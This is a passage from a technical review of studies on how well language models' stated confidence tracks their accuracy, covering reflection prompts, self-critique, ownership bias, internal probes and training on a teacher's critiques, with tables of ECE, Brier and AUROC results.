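The logic results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 had the largest fall in ECE in the table, from 0.483 to 0.286, but its AUROC hardly changed, so the second look mainly shifted the overall level of its confidence. Claude became worse on all three measures, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472. Kale suggests that long reasoning can produce false certainty. The 450-token cap on every output may also have contributed. That is short for a step-by-step solution to a hard puzzle, and a solution that breaks off before its conclusion counts as wrong.

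There is also some doubt about the figure itself. In July, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reported that Claude's ECE on logic fell from 0.34 to 0.27 after solving. That paper lists nine test sets, which differ from the later paper's, yet 22 of its 24 ECE and AUROC values for Claude and GPT-5.4 match the later paper's to within rounding. The only other mismatch is GPT-5.4's ECE on logic before solving, which is 0.38 in one paper and 0.483 in the other. At least one of the papers probably contains an error.

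Claude's Brier score of 0.456 supports the higher ECE figure, 0.472, over the lower one, 0.27. In Murphy's decomposition the uncertainty term cannot exceed 0.25, so the reliability term, which is the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy, must be at least about 0.21. That is close to the square of 0.472, which is 0.22, and well above the square of 0.27, which is 0.07. An ECE of 0.27 would be possible only if a minority of answers had very large gaps. In both papers, Claude's AUROC on logic fell from 0.77 to 0.70, so the second look did not help it rank its answers.

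The July paper also tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and their results were more uniform. Asking for confidence after the answer instead of before it lowered ECE in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject, mostly by 0.02 to 0.06, and left it unchanged in the other. AUROC rose in all 15, by 0.02 to 0.08. In these tests, the request before solving told the model to think briefly about the number of steps and possible failure modes, while the request afterwards asked only for a probability. The later request still did better, which suggests that seeing the answer matters more than being prompted to reflect.

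### Translated and local questions in Marathi

Kale repeated the October experiment in Marathi, a language of western India, after machine-translating all three question sets and having native speakers check samples. Translation changed ECE by 0.03 or less in nine of twelve comparisons and by 0.051 at most. The second look also had similar effects in Marathi, including worsening calibration on logic puzzles, where Claude's ECE rose from 0.332 before solving to 0.512 afterwards.

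Questions about local events gave a different result from TriviaQA, although both test factual recall. Three native speakers wrote 201 such questions from Marathi news reports, asking, for instance, which city a regional politician was visiting in 2023. When the models stated their confidence before answering, ECE was 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Claude, far higher than on TriviaQA in either language. When they stated it after answering, ECE fell to 0.287 and 0.255.

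The models probably began with far too much confidence about things they barely knew, and a doubtful answer then lowered their stated confidence. They remained poor at telling which answers were right. AUROC rose only from 0.521 to 0.579 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.558 to 0.616 for Claude, so a user would still learn little from the confidence stated for any one answer.

Kale warns against blaming the high ECE on local content alone. The local questions were also written by hand rather than translated, and human graders could award partial credit for them. These differences don't affect the comparison between confidence stated before and after the answer, which uses the same questions and grades.

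Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. Confidence was highest when the model had invented a fact, a name or a theorem, averaging 0.837 before the answer and 0.758 after it, a drop of only about eight points. The size of the drop did not differ significantly between inventions, gaps in knowledge and faulty reasoning, so a developer cannot use it to tell these errors apart.

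### With the answer, then again afterwards

Most applications need an answer anyway, and the model can state a confidence in the same reply. A second estimate is then useful only if it improves on the first. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA in September 2026. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave a short answer with a confidence. In a second call, the model received the same answer and estimated the probability that it was true. Meyer and colleagues call this second number P(True), although the model writes it out and it is not read from token probabilities.

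| Model | Confidence stated | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | With the answer | 0.0286 | 0.0422 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Afterwards | 0.1333 | 0.1321 | 0.920 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | With the answer | 0.0477 | 0.0491 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Afterwards | 0.0745 | 0.0611 | 0.959 |

The second look raised ECE for both models. DeepSeek's ECE rose because the model became underconfident. Its average confidence afterwards was 77.6% and its accuracy was 90.9%, a difference of 13.3 points that accounts for the whole ECE. Since its first confidences had an ECE of only 0.0286, they must have averaged at least 88%, so the second look lowered them by at least ten points on average, even though they were already well calibrated. Lowering confidence across the board worsens calibration on an easy dataset, and this one was easy for both models.

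Claude Sonnet 5's ECE and Brier score were slightly worse, but its AUROC was better. Both models' results rest on very few errors, nine by DeepSeek and eight by Claude on 99 questions. Ranking a single wrong answer differently could account for Claude's AUROC gain of 0.022. The gain also depended on the wording. Meyer and colleagues tried two rewordings, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across the 80% threshold. Claude's AUROC fell to 0.927 and 0.909 with these rewordings, below the 0.937 for confidence stated with the answer.

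The accuracy of the labels also matters. The researchers first graded 100 answers per model by automatic matching against TriviaQA's accepted answers, then read every answer marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right. In one case, the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model had correctly answered eight. They dropped one question, on the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed.

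This audit could only raise accuracy, because nobody reread the answers marked right, so it favors whichever prompt produces higher confidence. Measured against DeepSeek's original accuracy of 86%, the second look would have appeared about eight points underconfident and the first confidence two to eight points overconfident. Much of the contrast between them depends on correcting a handful of labels. The corrections look sound, so the result probably holds for DeepSeek on questions like these, but it's weak evidence about second looks in general.

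### An answer marked as the model's own

One reason a second look can fail is that models state more confidence in an answer when the conversation presents it as theirs. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) call this ownership bias in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They placed the same answer to the same question in either the model's turn or the user's turn of a chat, then asked the model to state its confidence in the answer.

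Their main test used six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each model rated all four options one at a time, including those it would not have chosen. They repeated the test with MMLU questions without options, with GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and with TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the average increase when the answer was in the model's own turn and the model stated a percentage.

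| Test | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| MMLU, no options given | 16.5 points | 0.148 |
| GSM8K | 10.1 points | 0.080 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.0 points | 0.063 |
| MMLU, multiple choice, GPT-5.2 only | 11.2 points | 0.087 |

The increase in confidence varied widely between models. On multiple-choice MMLU, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35.4 points for the larger Qwen model. The average increase was larger, at 26.8 points, when the models rated their confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high".

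These results are not what we would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which would raise confidence in answers placed in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model in effect treats an answer in its own turn as a sign that it must have been confident, since otherwise it would have answered differently. Their remedy, which requires no training, is to move the answer into the user's turn before asking the model for its confidence.

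The design probably makes this remedy look more effective than it would be in practice. Only one option in four is right, so the correct average confidence across all ratings is 25%, and almost anything that lowers confidence will lower ECE. The researchers also put three of the four "own" answers into the model's turn, and the model might never have given those answers itself. The wording changed along with the position, since one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The bias seems real, since it appears in all four tests and in a leading closed model. But the remedy could worsen calibration in a model like DeepSeek Flash, which was already underconfident on its second look.

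Showing a model its earlier answer also makes it less likely to change that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and then to choose again. Between the two choices, the model received agreeing, opposing or no advice, supposedly from another model. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible during the second choice, and in 32.5% when a placeholder hid it. Showing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it, which the researchers measured from token probabilities instead of asking for a number. A reflection prompt has to show the answer to ask about it, so it also biases the model toward confirming that answer.

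A model still has the knowledge that produced its answer when the label "your answer" is removed. Kim and Kang inserted answers from various sources where the model's own answer would go, without saying whose they were, and let the model write only the probability. On questions it had got wrong, the model still gave its own answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will rate "Sydney" highly whoever appears to have said it.

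Kim and Kang's small open models were also poor at judging answers in general. Their confidence in the correct reference answer was only 5.6 points higher than in a plausible wrong one. The two answers received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong one received more in 22%. The wording of a correct answer affected confidence more than correctness did. On TriviaQA, using the reference form of a name instead of another accepted form raised confidence by 11.4 points. When such a model reviews an answer, its confidence partly reflects how familiar the wording is.

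### What happens inside the model

A second look may also add little because the model has already computed its confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined whether a model computes its confidence when prompted for it, or computes it while processing the answer and retrieves it later. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B.

Their experiments changed the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token and layer. In one experiment, they copied the activations at the line break just after an answer with low stated confidence into a run with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in that run were unchanged. Copying in the other direction raised it. The effect at the line break peaked in earlier layers than the effect at the point where the model writes its confidence, which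 is consistent with information moving from the line break to that point. Blocking the flow of information between tokens also suggested that the model collected information from the answer, stored it at the line break and retrieved it from there.

If so, a prompt that asks only for a number mostly retrieves an existing judgment, and calling the request a reflection does not make the model re-examine its answer. This cannot be the whole mechanism, because when the researchers disrupted the answer and then restored only the activations at the line break, the model regained only part of its original confidence. The main experiments also used short answers and suppressed written reasoning, so they do not show how a model would use the new text it produces when a prompt makes it write out a check.

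A stored confidence judgment is useful only if it tracks accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for signals of both accuracy and stated confidence inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked.

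The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. Miao and Ungar compared the directions for accuracy and stated confidence by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the two directions were nearly at right angles. Two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles as well, so the signals for accuracy and stated confidence are about as unrelated as two random directions. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power.

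Stated confidence can still be useful when the directions are orthogonal, because activations along them can rise and fall together. The strongest correlation Miao and Ungar found between the two sets of directions was 0.40. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written an answer, so their result applies most directly to confidence stated beforehand.

The gap seems to persist after the answer. In the July paper, Kale trained probes on five open models after they had answered and compared the probes with the confidence the models stated at the same point. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.15 on logic and 0.07 on mathematics. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of graded answers and the models' stated confidence was not. It still suggests that a model can hold information about its errors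 that a plain second request does not bring out. Miao and Ungar go on to correct the stated confidence by steering the model's activations, which requires access to its internals.

Miao and Ungar also report worse results when one prompt asks for both a solution and a confidence. With a prompt that asked only for confidence, the activation directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. With the joint prompt they were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and recommend asking for confidence separately. But their joint prompt asks for the confidence first and the solution second, and they measured the activations before the model had written either. The reversal therefore came from the instruction to solve the problem, not from any written reasoning. It is also hard to reconcile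 with the good calibration that Meyer and colleagues found for confidence stated in the same reply as the answer, though Meyer and colleagues used larger models, which gave the answer first.

### Roles and reminders in the prompt

Small additions to a reflection prompt can matter more than the reflection itself. *Evaluating Large Language Models Through Role-Guide and Self-Reflection* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model, using RoSe (role-guided self-reflection), a method that prompts the model in numbered steps. In step 1, the model gives an answer and a confidence. In step 2, it is told to keep thinking, reflect on that answer, and state its answer and confidence again. An optional step 3 adds a hint, such as "My classmate thinks the answer is C", and has the model reflect again.

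Without a hint, reflection raised confidence but barely changed accuracy. On 1,645 questions about English grammar, accuracy went from 91.1% to 91.6% and confidence from 88.9% to 96.8%, which turned slight underconfidence into overconfidence. On 3,180 questions from Chinese legal examinations, accuracy went from 33.4% to 33.6% and confidence from 84.9% to 92.0%, which increased overconfidence from 51.5 to 58.4 percentage points. In one grammar example, the model gave the same wrong answer at all three steps, with confidences of 90%, 95% and 99%.

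DeepSeek Flash's confidence, by contrast, fell when it reviewed its answer. The prompts may explain the difference. RoSe has the model write an analysis at every step while it can see its earlier analysis and confidence, so each step can build on the last. Meyer and colleagues showed the model only its answer and asked for a confidence number.

The hints show that confidence followed accuracy only loosely. On the law questions, the third step gave a hint that named either the correct option or a random one, and presented it as a judge's view, a lawyer's view or simply "the answer".

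| Hint in step 3 | Option named | Accuracy after step 3 | Confidence after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is", no role | Correct | 77.1% | 94.7% |
| "The answer is", no role | Random | 34.7% | 94.0% |
| Judge | Correct | 63.6% | 94.3% |
| Judge | Random | 35.4% | 91.9% |
| Lawyer | Correct | 52.5% | 93.9% |
| Lawyer | Random | 38.8% | 93.1% |

The model followed the hint most closely when it was a bare statement, less when it came from a judge, and least when it came from a lawyer. Relying less on the hint lowered accuracy when the hint was correct and raised it slightly when the hint was random. Confidence barely changed. With the bare statement, accuracy was more than twice as high when the hint named the correct option as when it named a random one, but confidence differed by less than a point.

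The model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a correct hint in step 3 raised accuracy at step 1 from 33.4% to 73.7%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore measured the effects of reflecting and of following the hint together. The version without a hint gives the clearest evidence on reflection in their study.

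## Asking the model to find flaws in its own answer

A model that only has to rate its own answer tends to approve it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes the same tendency in code and documentation, where a model reviewing its own work suggests small improvements but rarely catches substantive errors. A reflection prompt can counter this tendency by telling the model to look for flaws. The model may then find real mistakes, or it may only become more doubtful about every answer, including the correct ones.

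### One review, three prompts

Mei and colleagues tested this on reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025, which are now old. In the first stage, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. In the second, a fresh session of the same model read the question and the earlier reasoning, then stated its confidence in the original answer without changing it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini took part in both stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking took part only in the first because it offered too little support for analyzing its reasoning.

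One of the three review prompts is neutral, another tells the model to "identify the flaws in the reasoning trace", and the strictest gives the same instruction but leaves out the confidence the model first stated. All three attribute the reasoning to "a model", and nothing marks the answer as the reviewer's own. The model's bias toward answers that appear in its own turn should therefore be weaker here than when it is asked to recheck its answer in the usual way.

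### Overconfidence before the review

The first stage covered five datasets. All four models got more than 90% right on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and on a selection from MMLU. Accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA and GPQA, and below 40% on SimpleQA, which includes only questions that at least one GPT-4 response got wrong. On these three harder datasets, the models still typically stated confidences above 85%, so ECE was highest where accuracy was lowest.

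Mei and colleagues measured this link by correlating accuracy with ECE across the five datasets. The correlation was −1 for Gemini, about −0.96 for DeepSeek R1 and −0.69 for Claude, which was also the best calibrated overall. They read a strong negative correlation as a sign of poor calibration. It does show that confidence fails to keep up with difficulty, but not by how much. Suppose a model is overconfident throughout and its average confidence on a dataset with accuracy $a$ is $\alpha + \beta a$. Then

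$$\text{ECE} = \alpha + \beta a - a = \alpha - (1-\beta)\,a,$$

and the correlation is exactly −1 for any $\beta$ below 1. A model that never adjusts its confidence ($\beta = 0$) gets the same correlation as one that makes nine-tenths of the right adjustment ($\beta = 0.9$). Each correlation also rests on only five points.

Rewording the first request made little difference. Asking for step-by-step analysis, or for a confidence at every step, did no better than asking for just an answer and a confidence, probably because reasoning models already work in steps. Asking for five guesses before the final answer lowered ECE for o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini, but it made Claude less accurate and less well calibrated.

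Longer reasoning had mixed effects. Mei and colleagues ran Claude and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. On GPQA, raising the effort from low to high increased average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. Results on StrategyQA hardly changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more, since a model cannot work out an obscure date by thinking longer.

Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, which rose with longer reasoning by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but in their results averaged over all five datasets, it improved both accuracy and calibration.

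### What the reviews changed

Reviewing an answer is also extra reasoning, and a neutral review, which doesn't ask the model to find flaws, had a similar effect on SimpleQA. Averaged over the three models, the neutral review raised ECE marginally overall. It lowered ECE on GPQA and StrategyQA but raised it on SimpleQA, and it raised the maximum calibration error on all three datasets. Asking the model to find flaws lowered ECE on every dataset, most on SimpleQA. When Mei and colleagues also withheld the model's first stated confidence, ECE fell on GPQA and SimpleQA but rose slightly on StrategyQA, where there was less overconfidence to remove.

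These averages combine opposite effects in different models. Review improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA when the prompt asked them to find flaws. It made Claude's calibration worse, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's stated confidences between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, while the share in almost every range below 80% fell. Mei and colleagues suggest that some undisclosed detail of Claude's implementation may be responsible, but o3-mini improved even though it is also a closed model.

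Mei and colleagues first published these findings as a preprint. The conference version of March 2026 reports the same results but limits the claim to "knowledge-intensive tasks" and moves the charts for individual models to an appendix. Its main text therefore shows mostly averages, although the abstract still mentions that Claude became worse.

The third prompt is harder to interpret than the other two, because the published examples suggest that removing the first model's stated confidence did not always work as intended. In one, DeepSeek R1 notes that its 95% confidence matches the first model's assessment, so the number must have remained somewhere in the reasoning text. In another, Claude had answered "March 2019" with 40% confidence. The reviewing model's response notes that the first model never named a month or gave a final answer in the required format, and states 10% confidence.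 Removing the line with the confidence had apparently removed the answer as well. Some of the caution that Mei and colleagues attribute to the missing confidence may have come from the missing answer.

### Three questions under review

Mei and colleagues print the full reviews of one question from each of the three harder datasets. The GPQA question is what two chemical reactions each produce, and its four options combine two candidates for the first product with two for the second. The StrategyQA question is whether the star Sirius is part of a constellation that represents an animal. The SimpleQA question is when a Pakistani minister announced that the government was considering a business council with China.

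| Question | Model | First answer | First confidence | Neutral review | Find flaws | Find flaws, confidence withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | o3-mini | Wrong | 95 | 95 | 75 | 80 |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Wrong | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| GPQA | DeepSeek R1 | Wrong | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| StrategyQA | o3-mini | Right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| StrategyQA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Right | 95 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
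| StrategyQA | DeepSeek R1 | Right | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| SimpleQA | o3-mini | Wrong | 70 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| SimpleQA | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Wrong | 40 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| SimpleQA | DeepSeek R1 | Wrong | 95 | 95 | 90 | 95 |

On the chemistry question, o3-mini chose option C with 95% confidence. The correct option was D, and C has both products wrong. In the neutral review, o3-mini called its steps well justified and stayed at 95%. When told to find flaws, it lowered its confidence to 75%. It objected that the reasoning skipped intermediate steps, didn't explain why the first product should have one geometric form and not the other, and covered the second reaction too briefly. It still called option C plausible and never suggested that either product was wrong. In the review with the confidence withheld, it made similar comments and gave 80%.

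o3-mini did not find its error. It criticized the solution for missing detail, a criticism that would apply to almost any short solution, and lowered its confidence. The question's contribution to the Brier score still improved, falling from 0.9025 to 0.5625 when the model was told to find flaws and to 0.64 when the confidence was withheld.

Claude and DeepSeek R1 chose option A, which gives the correct first product but the wrong second one. Both reasoned that the second reaction preserves the number of double bonds, so the prefix "hexahydro" in the starting material's name must reappear in the product's. But the two names are based on different ring systems, so the prefix need not carry over. All six reviews by these two models accepted the faulty reasoning. DeepSeek R1 objected to the step in the first reaction where a base removes a hydrogen atom, but only when the prompt did not show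 the confidence. Its earlier search for flaws, with the confidence shown, had found that step correct.

The reviews show why general doubts help so much on SimpleQA. o3-mini answered "June 2016" to one question with 70% confidence, then objected in its reviews that the date came from memory, with no source. The same objection applies to nearly every answer a model gives on SimpleQA without internet access, right or wrong. Because these models get most of SimpleQA wrong, lowering confidence in response to the objection improves ECE, even if the objection isn't evidence against this particular date.

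DeepSeek R1 repeated its earlier session's mistake when it reviewed the answer. The first session had put the end of the minister's term in April 2019, which seems inconsistent with the correct answer, June 2019. All three reviews accepted that term as accurate. One of them, despite an explicit instruction to find flaws, also cited official Pakistani and Chinese reports as confirmation of the wrong date.

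In the nine examples, average confidence in the six wrong answers fell from 81% to 67% when the prompt asked for flaws, while confidence in the three right ones stayed at 97%. But all three right answers are to one very easy question, so the drop may depend on how hard the question is rather than whether the answer is right. Mei and colleagues report ECE, maximum calibration error and accuracy for the full datasets, but not AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether the model found errors when it reviewed its answers or only lowered its confidence.

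### Doubt that follows the errors, and doubt that doesn't

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that typically span several files. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the probability that the change was correct. It could read the code but not run it. One version of the prompt asked the agent to review the change, and the other told it to find problems.

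With the ordinary prompt, the agents were far too optimistic. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average but succeeded 35% of the time. Asking the agents to look for bugs lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues then compared how much confidence dropped on changes that worked and on changes that failed. If the agents are finding errors, confidence should drop more on the failures.

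| Model | Tasks solved | Drop in confidence, successes | Drop in confidence, failures | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its confidence almost equally on successes and failures, so asking it to look for bugs made it more cautious but no better at spotting errors. Kaddour and colleagues also fitted a statistical correction to the model's ordinary estimates, which reduced ECE to 0.01 without any bug search. Those estimates separated successes from failures only weakly, so the correction must mostly have pulled them toward the overall success rate.

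Gemini and Claude seem to have found some real errors. Their confidence dropped two to four times as far on failures as on successes, and AUROC rose. But with 100 tasks per model, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and even Claude's better AUROC has a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.76.

In one of their cases, the reviewer searching for bugs found a specific error. The task was to make a book catalogue return an additional identifier, and the change added that identifier to the list of fields to fetch. This looked right to the ordinary reviewer, which gave it 85%. The reviewer searching for bugs traced the data further, found that a later function left the field out of the output, and gave the change 25%. The change failed. Unlike o3-mini's objections about chemistry, this one is specific to the code under review and would not apply if the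 code were correct.

The bug search also averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary review. Kaddour and colleagues did not give the ordinary reviewer the same number of steps, so the effect of the instruction is hard to separate from the effect of the extra steps. The extra reading probably matters, because a reviewer with access to the code can check a suspicion, whereas o3-mini could only reread the date it had recalled.

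In the same study, Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of success while an agent was still at work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. Its average calibration improved, with ECE falling from 0.31 to 0.21, but it became worse at telling which attempts would fail, with AUROC falling from 0.62 to 0.52, which is close to chance.

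Studies that measure error detection instead of confidence also suggest that models find few errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzes Song's experiment, in which a model reviewed 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of real errors flagged with the share of flags that were correct. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and review in the original session scored 27.1%. With scores this low, the reviewer must have missed most of the errors, raised mostly false alarms, or both.

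Song originally reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, based on the first run, but the reanalysis found no significant difference (p = 0.26). This weakens one reason to expect Mei and colleagues' design to work better than a review in the same conversation, although their reviewers stated a confidence, while Song's listed errors.

### Five rounds of self-critique

Zong and colleagues used a milder prompt in their five rounds of self-critique. They told the model to reassess the question and its previous reasoning, considering "any potential ambiguities, logical steps, or overlooked aspects", and then to give a refined answer and a new confidence. The four models were a small Llama model, a small Qwen model, and two distilled reasoning models, which DeepSeek made by training small Llama and Qwen models on the output of its larger R1.

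Of the six datasets, ComparisonQA and TriviaQA ask for a single fact, StrategyQA and HotpotQA require several, and MATH-500 and MATH-Perturb are mathematical. Averaged over the models, self-critique raised ECE and lowered AUROC on the factual datasets. Both measures improved slightly on the mathematical datasets. Accuracy did not improve notably on any of the six.

Zong and colleagues also give exact figures for two of the models, along with results for those models after training on a teacher's critiques.

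| Model | Dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, self-critique | Accuracy, trained | ECE, plain | ECE, self-critique | ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ComparisonQA | 69.7% | 68.4% | 70.0% | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA | 65.1% | 62.9% | 69.0% | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.179 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-Perturb | 37.8% | 37.4% | 40.0% | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.588 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | ComparisonQA | 52.4% | 52.3% | 52.6% | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.333 |
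| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | StrategyQA | 58.5% | 57.6% | 66.8% | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.176 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | MATH-Perturb | 65.1% | 65.1% | 69.1% | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.432 |

Self-critique raised ECE in all six rows, although two of the increases are only 0.001. On ComparisonQA, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE rose by 4.3 points while its accuracy fell by only 1.3. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the other 3 points came from higher confidence. Its AUROC rose only from 0.628 to 0.630, so confidence increased about equally for right and wrong answers.

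Neither model shows the slight average improvement in mathematics when it states its confidence in an answer, so that gain must come from the two Llama-based models, later rounds or a different form of the question. The distilled Qwen model's results on MATH-Perturb are also strange. Its ECE was 0.480 before any critique, but with 65% accuracy, stating 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only 0.35. It must therefore have stated low confidence in many right answers. Its AUROC was 0.274, which means that wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones, and self-critique left it almost unchanged.

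Zong and colleagues repeated every test, asking for uncertainty about the question as a whole instead of confidence in one answer. With or without self-critique, uncertainty gave the lower ECE on open-ended questions, while confidence did better on multiple-choice ones. In the uncertainty version, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 64.6% to 67.3% after self-critique, but its ECE rose from 0.283 to 0.308 and its AUROC fell from 0.507 to 0.464, so lost accuracy cannot explain the deterioration.

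Over the five rounds, Llama became steadily less confident and Qwen steadily more confident, while the two distilled reasoning models' confidence mostly stayed the same. Zong and colleagues suggest that repetition amplifies a tendency each model already has. If so, more rounds of the same prompt won't bring different models closer to the right level of confidence.

### Training on a teacher's critiques

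Because prompting gave weak results, Zong and colleagues trained models to critique confidence, a method they call CritiCal. A small model answers 2,000 questions and states its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o then compares each answer with the reference solution and writes a short critique on whether the confidence was too high, too low or about right. The small model learns to write such critiques itself, which takes about half an hour of training on one graphics card.

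The teacher has the correct answer, which no reflection prompt provides. On StrategyQA, training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.226 to 0.179 and the distilled model's from 0.261 to 0.176. The gains were smaller on MATH-Perturb and almost nonexistent on ComparisonQA. Zong and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reasoning, since a one-fact answer contains little to critique.

Much of the improvement in calibration seems to come from better answers. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose by 3.9 points and ECE fell by 4.7 for Qwen2.5-7B, while accuracy rose by 8.3 and ECE fell by 8.5 for the distilled model. The two changes were also similar in size on MATH-Perturb. If a model is overconfident, the extra right answers alone could explain most of the fall in ECE. But AUROC on StrategyQA also rose, from 0.612 to 0.644 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.559 to 0.630 for the distilled model, so the models'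 stated confidence also became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Training on critiques from one subject also improved calibration in another. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on MATH-Perturb fell from 0.609 to 0.571 after training on StrategyQA critiques, compared with 0.588 after training on mathematics. Training on StrategyQA target confidences without critiques did not lower the ECE, which was 0.610 or 0.625 depending on the targets.

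Zong and colleagues also report that a student model can surpass its teacher, GPT-4o. On MATH-Perturb, the distilled student had an ECE of 0.432 after training, compared with 0.526 for GPT-4o, but the student already had a lower ECE before training, at 0.480. On StrategyQA, GPT-4o remained far better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.103.

### Other studies of repeated revision

*Beyond Accuracy* tested a loop in which the model answers a question, writes feedback on its answer, and uses the feedback to revise it. The experiments ran Llama-2-7B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled Llama on questions from all 57 MMLU subjects. Over successive rounds, ECE tended to rise and high-confidence answers became less accurate. Some of this worsening in calibration came from lower overall accuracy, since Llama-2's answers generally got worse with each round of plain revision.

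This result is limited evidence about reflection prompts for two reasons. The confidence came from token probabilities, so the models never stated a number. The calibration errors were also very large, with the distilled model's ECE above 0.7. An overconfident model can reach that figure only if it is right less than 30% of the time, and random guessing on MMLU is right 25% of the time. Either the models were close to guessing, or the procedure misread their answers or probabilities.

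*Beyond Accuracy* also tests a statistical correction of the probabilities, applied before the rounds of revision, after each round or once at the end. The abstract recommends correcting after each round, but in the results a single correction at the end gives the lowest ECE. The results are easier to explain, because each revision changes the answers and their probabilities, so an earlier correction no longer fits.

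*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) followed newer models through five turns of neutral requests, such as asking for more detail or for the reasons behind an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average confidence fell by 3.2 points, mostly on open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2's changed by less than a point. Factual questions showed almost no drift in any model. The study used only 15 questions per model, and its calibration figures are hard to believe. GPT-5.2's ECE rose from 0.355 to 0.629 even though its average confidence barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when it answered the same questions again in separate sessions, which shared no information. These changes probably come from the scoring, especially since a third of the questions had no single correct answer.

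*When Does a Second Model Help?* cites an experiment by Song in which a second round of review lowered performance and raised the number of false alarms by 62%. Song attributes this to the same model amplifying its earlier mistakes instead of gaining a new perspective. A model that must report something on every pass may also run out of real errors to report.

### Why critique helps in one study and hurts in another

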